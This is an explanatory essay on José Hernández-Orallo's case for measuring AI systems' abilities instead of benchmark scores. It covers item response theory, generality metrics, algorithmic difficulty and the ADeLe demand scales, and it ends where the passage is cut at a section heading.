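# José Hernández-Orallo's case for measuring the abilities of AI systems rather than their scores on tasks

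## Task performance and ability, and the argument for measuring the second

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence in machines, people and other animals. He is Director of Research at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València. He argues that researchers should describe a general-purpose AI system by its abilities, such as how well it reasons or plans, and that an average score on a collection of test questions is a poor substitute.

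Hernández-Orallo made the case in a survey, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, which *Artificial Intelligence Review* published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, and in a long book, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). The survey grew out of a 2014 summer-school lecture. The formula and most of the examples that follow come from an earlier, openly available version of the survey, *AI Evaluation* (2016). That version is marked as largely superseded by the journal article, but the article's abstract keeps the same classification of tests and the same contrast between tasks and abilities.

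Three terms recur in this work. An item is a single question or problem in a test. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items on which researchers score AI systems, usually by average accuracy. A construct, a term from psychology, is a property that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour, such as reasoning ability or anxiety.

### What an average score records

Most AI research uses what Hernández-Orallo calls task-oriented evaluation: testers judge a system by how well it performs the particular tasks they set it. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual measure as a weighted average:

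Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every problem μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of problems, and μ is one problem in M. R(π, μ) is the system's result on μ, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula uses the expected result, E, because a system may answer differently on different runs. The weight p(μ) is the probability of drawing μ. If all problems have equal weight and each answer is scored 1 or 0, Φ is plain accuracy.

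A tester can also report the worst or best result in the set. Hernández-Orallo adds in a footnote that when a research team chooses the problems for testing its own method, the average it reports may be a best case.

He sorts tests into three kinds. One, human discrimination, uses people as judges or as the standard of comparison. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. In 2014 the organisers of one such contest, at the Royal Society in London, announced a historic pass because a chatbot had convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity "preposterous", since earlier contests had produced much the same results. More fundamentally, he objects that the test detects resemblance to humans and doesn't measure degrees of anything else.

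Problem benchmarks fit the formula directly. Hernández-Orallo's main example is the UCI repository, a public library of datasets from which machine-learning researchers commonly selected ten or twenty to show that a new method outperformed others. The remaining kind of evaluation, peer confrontation, pits systems against each other, as in computer chess or robot football. The opponents are in effect part of the problem set, so a result means little unless we know which systems they were.

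### The argument, premise by premise

The case for measuring something else has four steps.

1. A score belongs to a system and a set of tasks together.
2. Systems and their designers can specialise to a known set of tasks.
3. People want general systems for tasks that nobody has prepared them for.
4. So people need a description of such systems that carries over to new tasks.

A score describes a system and a benchmark together, since Φ in the formula depends on M and p as well as on π. Suppose a benchmark is half arithmetic and half reading. One system gets 90% of the arithmetic and 30% of the reading, and another gets 60% of each, so both score 60%. If the benchmark's makers change the mix to nine arithmetic items for every reading item, the first system rises to 84% and the second stays at 60%, although neither system has changed. Neither average shows which system could summarise a contract.

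Specialisation makes the problem worse. Hernández-Orallo's standard example is the "big switch", a program that recognises which type of problem it faces and applies a ready-made solution for that type. It can do very well on a small public benchmark and be useless on problems slightly different from those in it. This is called evaluation overfitting, and it can happen without dishonesty when researchers study the benchmark, learn what works, and build that knowledge into the system. He argues that such benchmarks partly evaluate the researchers, and for the same reason he credits the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov to the team behind the Deep Blue program.

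The survey recommends several repairs. Testers can use very large problem sets, generate fresh problems, keep items secret until the day of the test, or sample a wider variety of problems. Secrecy alone isn't enough, because it stops people from preparing for particular items but doesn't show how well a system would do on other kinds of problem. An advocate of benchmarks could reply that a broad secret benchmark is as good a forecast as anyone can expect. Hernández-Orallo's best counterexample is a competition in general game playing, where preparing for a specific game is hard because entrants learn the rules only when play begins. Yet he wrote that many of the good players there would be helpless at the Atari video games of another benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, and vice versa. The example is a decade old, and today's systems are far broader.

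The step about unprepared tasks depends on what AI is for, and Hernández-Orallo contrasts definitions from two founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy defined it as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. By Minsky's definition, AI has made great progress. Machines surpassed people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at cryptography in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s. But no system of 2016 could do, or learn to do, all of these things, and each success came without anything most people would call intelligence. By McCarthy's definition, researchers could not agree whether machines had become more intelligent in fifty years. Hernández-Orallo was bothered most by the lack of any test that could settle the dispute.

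He then restates McCarthy's goal without the word "intelligence", as getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen". His examples in 2016 were assistants, cognitive robots and smart houses, which users would adapt to their own purposes. Few such systems existed then, and he gives this as one reason task scores had seemed sufficient for so long. This part of the argument is stronger now, because language-model assistants fit the description much better than anything he could point to in 2016.

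Hernández-Orallo argues that the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a general ability to do well at new tasks. The theorems show that, over all possible problems and under certain probability distributions, no method does better on average than any other. If the real world were like that, "good at new tasks" would mean nothing. But he says the theorems apply only if shuffling the problems would leave their probabilities unchanged, so that a problem and its opposite are equally likely. Real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, and they have regularities that a system can exploit.

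This reply shows that one system can be better than another across the problems people actually meet, but not that a short list of abilities will capture the difference. The four steps establish a need, but whether anything meets it is an empirical question. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this. He headed that half of the survey "Towards ability-oriented evaluation" and warned that some of its proposals might go in the wrong direction.

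### Abilities as constructs

Ability-oriented evaluation describes a system by general properties that explain and predict its performance across many tasks, including new ones. For Hernández-Orallo, a cognitive ability is a property that lets a system do well across "a range of information-processing tasks". These tasks must require the ability, so that performance suffers without it. This requirement makes the approach more than a change of perspective from problems to systems, which he admits it may look like. The ability need not be sufficient for the tasks. Driving a car, for example, takes spatial ability and much else. The ability must also be general, because a property that helped with only one task would just be skill at that task.

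Hernández-Orallo says that tasks are instruments for measuring abilities, which are constructs. A thermometer is likewise an instrument for measuring temperature, and one can swap a mercury thermometer for an electronic one and still measure temperature. The distinction hardly matters for a chess program that only has to win at chess, because its owner cares about the task itself. But a tester who claims to measure reasoning has to show construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure, because a system could score highly on a "reasoning" benchmark by remembering similar questions.

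Measuring abilities also requires identifying them. In human psychology, the widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hernández-Orallo observes that the broad abilities look rather like the subfields in an AI textbook. The resemblance is suggestive at most, since psychologists derived the scheme from people's test results. In a later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, he drew up his own taxonomy of 14 abilities for AI systems.

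A benchmark can be named after an ability without measuring it. AI researchers have long run a planning competition, and planning is more general than any single task. But Hernández-Orallo points out that the entrants, which were designed only to plan, could not work out for themselves when a problem called for planning. In his sense, a system has the ability to plan when it can use planning for some other end. He makes a similar criticism of BIG-bench, a large benchmark for language models that he co-authored with many others. Its subtitle describes it as quantifying "capabilities", but he remarks on his home page that, despite the title, it measures only performance.

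Hernández-Orallo thinks task-oriented evaluation is the right method for specialised systems, and he names engineering, medicine and military devices as fields where it belongs. A hospital that buys software to spot fractures needs to know its error rate on X-rays like the hospital's own, not its general abilities. The survey treats specific tasks and general abilities as the ends of one scale, with no sharp boundary between them. One can widen a class of tasks step by step, from a single game to all board games to everything that takes planning.

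### Why not give machines an IQ test?

Psychologists have spent more than a century refining tests designed to measure constructs, and the obvious shortcut is to give those tests to machines. In February 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed doing so. In *A challenge to Watson* (2011), he offered to have experts build a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could supply data and algorithms tailored to the type of test. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm in advance, and only a machine that passed this level would count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

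Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied, in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, that somebody already had. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, had described a Perl program of about 960 lines, an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The program was a big switch in its simplest form, and it searched each question for keywords. If it found "number" and "sequence", for instance, it checked whether the digits formed an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression, a Fibonacci series or one of a few other stock patterns. For questions that asked for a missing piece of two words, it ran through a list of 25,143 words until something fitted.

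The program averaged 96.27 over twelve tests, where the average human score is about 100, but nobody involved thought it intelligent. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but got 59 and 60 on two others. It did well on tests that relied on number patterns and badly on tests that required general knowledge or a grasp of language. Human scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is why a single IQ score is useful for describing a person. The program's skills were not connected in this way, so its 96 was an average over whatever mix of questions the twelve tests happened to contain.

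The experiment provides limited evidence. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could accept. For questions it could not handle, such as those with pictures, they credited it with the score expected from random guessing. They had also studied the common question types beforehand, so Hernández-Orallo concedes that the program reached only the first level of Detterman's challenge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note in its favour that it could pass tests it had not seen, as long as the question types were familiar. That is enough to refute the idea that an average IQ score proves a machine is intelligent, but they need other arguments to show that passing a new, secret battery of tests would not prove it either.

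One problem concerns how the examiners would choose the items. If machines began to pass, the examiners would be tempted to replace the items that machines could solve with ones they could not. Websites did the same with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors had to type to prove they were human, by distorting the letters further each time programs learned to read them. A battery made this way would separate people from the current year's machines, but there would be no particular reason to think it measured intelligence.

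Most human tests also assume that the test-taker can read the instructions, so psychologists use different tests for small children and people with some disabilities, and don't give the standard ones to animals. A more serious problem is that psychologists established the link between test items and abilities by studying people, and it may not hold for machines. In humans, skill at completing series correlates strongly with general intelligence, but a 960-line program can also complete series. Reading distorted letters probably has very little to do with intelligence in humans, who do it without thinking, but machines of that period struggled with it.

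Difficulty raises the same problem. Psychologists usually call an item hard when few people solve it. Machines have no natural population to count over, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". A programmer can build a system that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

These arguments also apply to Hernández-Orallo's own earlier work. In the late 1990s he helped to devise the C-test, a set of series-completion problems whose difficulty was measured mathematically rather than by human success rates. Sanghi and Dowe's program scored slightly better than people on that test as well. Its mathematical basis therefore did not make up for its covering only one kind of problem. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, the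 earliest from the 1960s. Very few attempted more than one kind of test, and the designers of many had built in part or most of the solution.

Still, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that some IQ tests were better than any test AI researchers had devised for AI systems, and more informative than chess, quiz shows or the Turing test. They wanted to keep the psychologists' aim of measuring constructs and much of their statistics, including item response theory, which relates the chance of success on an item to the item's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. They rejected the human-made items and the use of a human population to derive the scores. Hernández-Orallo instead proposed "universal psychometrics", a science of measurement for any system that thinks or behaves.

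### The book and how readers took it

*The Measure of All Minds* is Hernández-Orallo's 568-page attempt at that science. He treats living creatures as a special case among possible minds, and asks whether the difficulty of a task can be derived from the task itself and whether a general factor of intelligence could exist for all minds. The book won the 2018 PROSE Award for computing and information sciences. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, called it an important step towards a less human-centred understanding of intelligence. Detterman, whose challenge Hernández-Orallo had turned down, endorsed it as a "necessary first step" in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence. Publishers choose such endorsements, and two of the others came from Hernández-Orallo's co-authors Dowe and Ute Schmid.

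The blog Bayesian Investor reviewed the book less favourably in March 2017. The reviewer thought the best parts brought rigour to the subject, but found the book sometimes poorly focused and said it achieved less of what its author set out to do than the classics the review compared it with. The reviewer wondered for nearly 200 pages whether to keep reading, then hoped the C-test would provide an objective measure of IQ, but lost that hope when the book reported how the Perl program had undermined the test.

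Hernández-Orallo later gave a similar account in an interview (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, 2025), where he said that the book does not define intelligence and that it "primarily highlights all the things that don't work".

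## Difficulty, item response theory and the search for a universal scale

To report an ability as a number, a tester needs a scale, and Hernández-Orallo uses difficulty. A score of 60% describes results on one test. If the tester instead reports the level of difficulty up to which a system usually succeeds and above which it usually fails, the result also applies to other problems, provided that someone can work out how difficult they are. The idea dates back to at least 1927, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike used the word "altitude" for the degree of difficulty at which someone attains a given percentage of success. Hernández-Orallo quotes him in *From Tasks to Tests*, a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds* (2017).

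The hard part is working out how difficult each problem is. Psychologists infer this from test-takers' results. Hernández-Orallo has applied their method to AI systems, but since the late 1990s he has also tried to derive difficulty from the problem itself, without needing test results.

### Item response theory

The psychologists' standard tool is item response theory (IRT). Hernández-Orallo's survey uses its three-parameter logistic model:

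p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the system's ability, and p(θ) is its chance of answering the item correctly. The other letters describe the item:

- b is its difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A system whose ability equals b has a chance of success halfway between c and 1, which is 50% if guessing is impossible.
- a is its discrimination, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises around b.
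- c is the chance of getting it right by guessing. For a question with four options, one would expect 0.25.

The survey's example is an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. A system of ability 2 has a chance of about 0.26 of solving it, a system of ability 3 has 0.55, and a system of ability 4 has 0.84. The item therefore separates systems in this range well. It is of little use for comparing two weak systems or two very strong ones, because the chance is only 0.11 at ability 0 and very strong systems will almost certainly solve it.

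The model also shows how an average score can mislead. If items have a = 1.5 and no guessing, a system of ability 3 has a 95% chance of success on an item of difficulty 1 and a 5% chance on an item of difficulty 5. On a test with 80 of the easy items and 20 of the hard ones, it will score about 77%. If the testers reverse the proportions, it will score about 23%, even though its ability is still 3.

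In practice, testers start out knowing neither the abilities nor the difficulties. They estimate everything from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each system and a column for each item. One common method begins with rough estimates of ability, such as each system's number of right answers, and finds the item parameters that fit them best. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats. The result is somewhat circular, because systems count as able if they solve difficult items, and items count as difficult if only able systems solve them. This is harmless within a single table but causes problems when the set of systems changes.

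IRT also makes tests shorter, because testers can choose items to suit the system. An adaptive test works like this:

1. The tester gives the system an item of middling difficulty.
2. The tester estimates the system's ability from its answers so far.
3. The next item is the one that provides the most information near that estimate, so it is usually harder after a success and easier after a failure.
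4. The tester stops when the margin of error is small enough.

In the survey's example, the procedure estimated an ability of −0.21 with a standard error of 0.15. A strong system and a weak one may both get about half of their items right on an adaptive test, so only their estimated abilities distinguish them. Hernández-Orallo complained in 2016 that none of the AI benchmarks he had surveyed was adaptive.

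### Classifiers as test-takers

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried IRT on classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2019) treats each example in a data set as an item and each classifier as a test-taker. The same four researchers had already reported experiments of this kind in a 2016 conference paper, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, using 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods. They added seven artificial classifiers, including a "perfect" one that always gave the answer in the key and another that never did.

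One of their data sets was a toy problem with 200 points in three categories, and they had deliberately added noise to 10% of it. For 180 of the points, IRT behaved as expected, and better classifiers were more likely to be right. The other 20, which were exactly the noisy points, had negative discrimination, meaning that weak classifiers got them right more often than strong ones. When a point has the wrong label, a good classifier puts it in the category where it belongs, and the answer key counts this as an error.

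The same items also led to many classifiers receiving a higher estimated ability than the perfect one. Under the model, success on an item with negative discrimination counts as evidence of low ability, so the perfect classifier lost credit for agreeing with the bad labels. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues removed those items, it came first, as it should. They were cautious about recommending this in general, because an odd item in real data may be unusual but correctly labelled. In a data set on heart disease, they found negative discrimination mostly among patients who resembled those in the other category.

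The estimates of the guessing parameter, c, were also puzzling. With three categories, c should be about a third, but it was 0.71 for one item and almost zero for others. They concluded that c had nothing to do with guessing in this setting and only gave the model more freedom to fit the data. A formula can therefore fit a new kind of test-taker even when its parameters no longer mean what they used to.

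The most useful product of the work was probably a plot of each classifier's accuracy against item difficulty. On the heart data, a method that labels each patient from the two most similar known patients had an overall accuracy of 93%. It was the best classifier on items of low and medium difficulty but the second-worst on the hardest group. A hospital with mostly routine cases and one that takes difficult referrals should not choose the same program, and the overall accuracies do not show this.

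### Separating capability from generality

Two systems can solve the same number of problems even though one is reliable up to a certain difficulty and the other's successes and failures are scattered across easy and hard problems. To capture this difference, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, proposed a fourth quantity, generality, which measures how sharply a system's success falls as items get harder. They meant it as the counterpart of discrimination, which measures how sharply success on an item rises as systems get better.

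Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, developed this into a pair of measures. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, where the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

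S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. One system solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Another solves half the problems at every level, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Both have a capability of 5, and both score 50% if problems are evenly distributed over the scale. But the first system is far easier to use safely, because anyone who knows a problem's difficulty knows whether the system will solve it.

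To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success is unrelated to difficulty. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found an average of 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells mostly scored close to zero, which suggests that the number of smells was a poor guide to what a rat would find hard.

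The comparison most relevant to AI tested 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had very high capability, between 11 and 12, but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the type they were built for, but failed easy ones that followed another pattern. Neither an average nor a single ability score would have revealed this specialization.

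The group also tested the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general intelligence explains less of the differences among more able people. After separating capability from generality, they found no sign that generality declines as capability increases. The two were almost unrelated in the mazes, with a correlation of 0.03, and in the letter series more capable people tended to be more general. The correlation was 0.92 for object recognition by humans, macaques and six neural networks, but the researchers suspected that the narrow range of difficulties had produced this result.

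The name "generality" slightly overstates what this quantity measures. For a set of mazes, it measures only how evenly someone solves mazes, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't replace the psychological idea of a broad mental capacity. It also depends completely on the difficulty scale, so a perfectly reliable system will look erratic if the scale puts problems in the wrong order.

### The population problem

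The main objection to IRT for AI is that its numbers are population-dependent, meaning that they change with the other systems in the analysis. If testers fit the model to fifty systems and, as is usual, set zero at the average ability, a fairly good system might get +1. If they refit it a year later with fifty much stronger systems, the same system might get −1 for exactly the same answers.

Hernández-Orallo makes this objection himself. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) was a tutorial on the method for researchers who work on language processing, and he used his part to explain its limits. He said that the population of AI systems is often "too volatile/arbitrary". In the classifier experiment, for example, the researchers got enough test-takers by changing the settings of each method and counting every version as a separate classifier, so the population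 depended on which versions they chose to build. Human populations also differ from one another, but nobody can change their makeup so quickly.

A standard defence is that if the old and new groups answered some of the same items, testers can use those items to line up the two scales. When the model fits well, the items' relative difficulties should be about the same whichever group took the test. This assumption is reasonable for people, because what one group finds hard another usually finds hard too. It is riskier for AI systems, since a new training method may make one kind of item trivial and leave another as hard as before. The order of difficulty then changes, and shifting the scale cannot correct that.

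Benchmark designers can make this problem worse by choosing items that current systems fail. Such items look difficult partly because of which systems failed them, and Hernández-Orallo warned in the tutorial about circularity in this kind of adversarial testing.

A second limitation, which he also called critical, is that ordinary IRT can't predict success on a new item, because it can't assign the item a difficulty until several systems have attempted it. This defeats much of the purpose of measuring abilities. His group has had some success training another program to estimate difficulty from an item's text. But if the program learned from IRT difficulties, its estimates still depend on the population of systems whose results produced those difficulties.

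The alternative is intrinsic difficulty, which depends only on the item. The tutorial uses addition as its example. Most people would find 316184915 + 269435716 harder than 39 + 96, and the number of digits explains much of the difference. But 111111111 + 333333333 is easy despite its length, so a good formula also needs to include the number of carries and the variety of digits. A short list of features may be enough for addition, but nobody has such a list for writing a contract or planning a journey. Hernández-Orallo's group later turned to written scales that raters use to judge what each item requires.

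### Difficulty from computation

In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo gives a much more ambitious answer. He measures a task's difficulty by how much computation it takes to find a way of doing it. If this works, difficulty is a mathematical property of the task and is the same for a child, a crow and a language model.

The mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Leonid Levin's version, known as Kt, also counts running time:

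Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)], over all programs p that output x

Because Kt counts a program's running time as well as its length, it is a natural measure of how much search is needed to find the program. A systematic search that gives more time to shorter programs takes roughly 2^Kt steps to find one that works, so each extra unit of Kt doubles the number of steps.

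The C-test applies a variant of this measure to letter series. A program generates the series and checks that each has a clear continuation. The survey gives three examples, with k for complexity:

| k | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The first moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one going backwards from a through z and y, and the other going forwards through a, c and e. The pattern in the third is harder to see. The order does not depend on anyone's test results, but in preliminary experiments people did worse as k increased, and their C-test scores correlated with their IQ scores. This is the best evidence that computational difficulty is related to what humans find difficult, though only for one narrow type of problem.

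Later researchers extended the approach from letter series to agents that act in an environment and receive rewards. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as weighted average performance over all computable environments, where an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so the simplest environments count most. Hernández-Orallo uses the same weighted average for ordinary benchmarks, whose designers choose the weights instead of deriving them from theory.

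Hernández-Orallo acknowledges in his survey that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so testers have to use approximations such as Kt. He also notes that most randomly generated environments are bad tests, because every agent gets the same score or becomes stuck after a few steps.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A theorem guarantees that changing the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, changes any object's complexity by at most a fixed constant. The constant is negligible for very long objects, but for a series of ten letters it could easily exceed the gap between a k of 9 and a k of 14, and so reverse their order. Legg and Hutter's weights make this dependence worse because they favour tiny environments, where the choice of machine matters most. Computational difficulty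 no longer depends on a population, but the tester still has to make an arbitrary choice of reference machine, which is at least stable because the machine doesn't change every few months.

Simple programs could still pass similar tests. By Hernández-Orallo's account, the keyword-matching program's respectable IQ scores "sharply dashed" this research in 2003, at least as a route to general intelligence tests for machines. Knowing exactly how hard an item is doesn't tell a tester whether the system solved it with the intended ability. The generality metric helps a little because it can expose a program that solves hard series but fails easy ones, though a designer who knows the test can get around this by adding the missing patterns.

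### One framework for humans, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo responded by widening the project. In *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, he describes universal psychometrics, which draws on algorithmic information theory, human psychometrics and research on animal cognition. It covers any system that can take in observations and act, including people, animals, robots, and groups or hybrids of these. A task is another interactive system with a score attached. An ability is defined over a class of tasks, and merging two classes gives a more general ability, up to general intelligence. Difficulty comes from the tasks themselves, so the measurements should be absolute. He makes an exception for social abilities, where performance depends on who else is present.

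A fully universal test would have to work without any prior knowledge of the test subject. It would use rewards in place of written instructions, as animal researchers do. The tester could change the interface for each species but would have to keep the difficulty the same. The test would have to be adaptive, starting with very simple environments. It should give a rough score quickly and a better one if the subject has more time.

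Hernández-Orallo argues that AI already poses the problem of universal measurement, because machines can differ from each other more than animal species do and because people increasingly work in combination with them. This is his answer to the possible objection that human tests work well because they are made for humans, and that a test meant for every kind of subject would measure all of them poorly. He accepts that measurement gets harder as testers know less about the subject.

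He and his colleagues built a prototype test and gave it to humans and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. The scores made sense within each group but didn't reflect the real difference between the two. In another analysis of humans and Q-learning agents on this type of test, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that the two groups had similar capability and that the machines were more general. Nobody took these results to mean that a simple learning algorithm was as intelligent as a person. Hernández-Orallo blamed the prototype, which had only simple patterns, no noise and no other agents.

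## Demand scales and ability profiles

This research led to a working method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which measures difficulty with written scales. A rater reads an item and judges how much of each ability it requires, without calculating the length of a program or waiting for many systems to attempt the item. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. Hernández-Orallo was a corresponding author of both.

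### The scales

The scales were developed from Hernández-Orallo's taxonomy of 14 abilities, which he meant to apply to both people and machines. Researchers had already written 14 rubrics for this taxonomy to study AI in the workplace, but those recorded only whether a task needed an ability, not how much of it. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven abilities that apply to text and split three, which gave 11 cognitive scales. They added five scales for knowledge and two for features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability.

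| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
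| Extraneous | atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared before in books, tests or on the internet. It matters because a system may have memorised a familiar item. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are right, are harder than one but need no more quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also record each item's unguessability, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

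Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three example items for every level. One illustration is a well-known test of understanding false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This test may be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make levels comparable across scales, the researchers used a rule of thumb that places an item at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people would almost always include at least one who could solve it. The group would have 100 people for level 2 and 100,000 for level 5.

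This rule guided the writing of the rubrics, but the researchers did not check it against human results. In a follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors write that ADeLe "lacks global norming". They recalibrated the scales with human results from tests such as the PISA school assessments, and used language models to extrapolate from the people tested to the world population. On the recalibrated scales, current AI systems were stronger relative to humans in knowledge than in their other abilities. So a 4 in knowledge and a 4 in reasoning in an original ADeLe profile may not be equally rare among people.

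Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to apply the rubrics, though people could also apply them by hand. For each item and each scale, they gave the model the rubric and told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. With 16,108 items and 18 scales, this produced 289,944 ratings.

### From answers to an ability

Once the items have ratings, measuring a system takes five steps:

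1. The tester runs the system on all the items and marks its answers.
2. For each demand, the tester sorts items by level and discards those where some other demand is higher.
3. The tester calculates the share of the remaining items that the system solved at each level.
4. The tester fits a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
5. The system's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

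Zhou and colleagues call the items that remain after step 2 the "dominant slice". If an item needs level-2 science and level-5 logic, failure on it provides little evidence about science. The rule therefore keeps an item at level 2 of a demand only if all its other demands are at level 2 or lower. Items that require only one ability would be cleaner, but they are very rare.

In the preprint's example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, was measured on knowledge of natural sciences. It solved 62% of the 3,785 items in the dominant slice. Its curve passes 50% at level 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. As in item response theory, this means the model has an even chance of success at that level, not that it is certain to succeed below it.

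If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items, average accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate within each level would stay the same. The calculation also uses no other system's answers, so the result doesn't depend on which other systems are tested.

The ability score still depends on which items the battery contains at each level. The dominant-slice rule allows ties, so an item that needs level-4 science and level-4 logic counts towards both curves. A system that fails the item because of the logic also gets a lower science score. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices depend on how the demands correlate in the battery.

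They also define ability formally as the area under the curve, the same quantity Hernández-Orallo had earlier used for capability. For a curve with slope *a* that passes 50% at level *b*, the area is

ability = (1/a) · ln(1 + e^(ab))

For a capable system, the area is almost exactly *b*. With a = 1.5 and b = 4, it is 4.002. The two differ for very weak systems. If a system would fail half the items even at level 0, *b* is 0, but with a slope of 1 the area is about 0.7. Using the area prevents negative abilities, which would make no sense on a scale that starts at zero.

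An ability profile gives a system's levels on all 18 abilities, so that a tester can compare them with the demands of an item. The preprint illustrates this with four dimensions, where a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the item needs level 4 of the second and the system has only level 2. The tester predicts failure and can explain why. The tester can also predict what would help, such as a system with more of the second ability or a version of the item that needs less of it.

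### What the benchmarks contain

The researchers took their items from 20 benchmarks covering 63 tasks, mainly from papers at AI conferences in 2024. They chose benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75% and whose answers could be graded automatically. They began with 21,996 items and removed those that GPT-4o flagged as wrong, subjective or ambiguous, and those on which two grading models disagreed.

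Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues used the demand scales to check whether each benchmark measures what its designers say it measures. A good test of logical reasoning should include items that require different levels of logical reasoning, so that it can separate weak systems from strong ones, and those items should demand little else. Few benchmarks met both conditions. A set of civil service examination questions, described as a test of logical reasoning, also had considerable demands on most other dimensions. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time had items of nearly uniform difficulty. Most items in the battery required no mind modelling or spatial reasoning.

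In a blog post after the *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team scored 14 of the benchmarks for construct validity. The highest score was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. Nine benchmarks got 0%, including the sets drawn from the SAT and the American law-school admission test. The percentages appear to be the share of listed dimensions that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure. By the preprint's standard, a benchmark needs enough items at every level of an ability, so it can score 0% even if all its items require the abilities it claims to measure. The scores also depend on how the team translated labels such as "critical thinking" into ADeLe's dimensions.

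### What size and reasoning change

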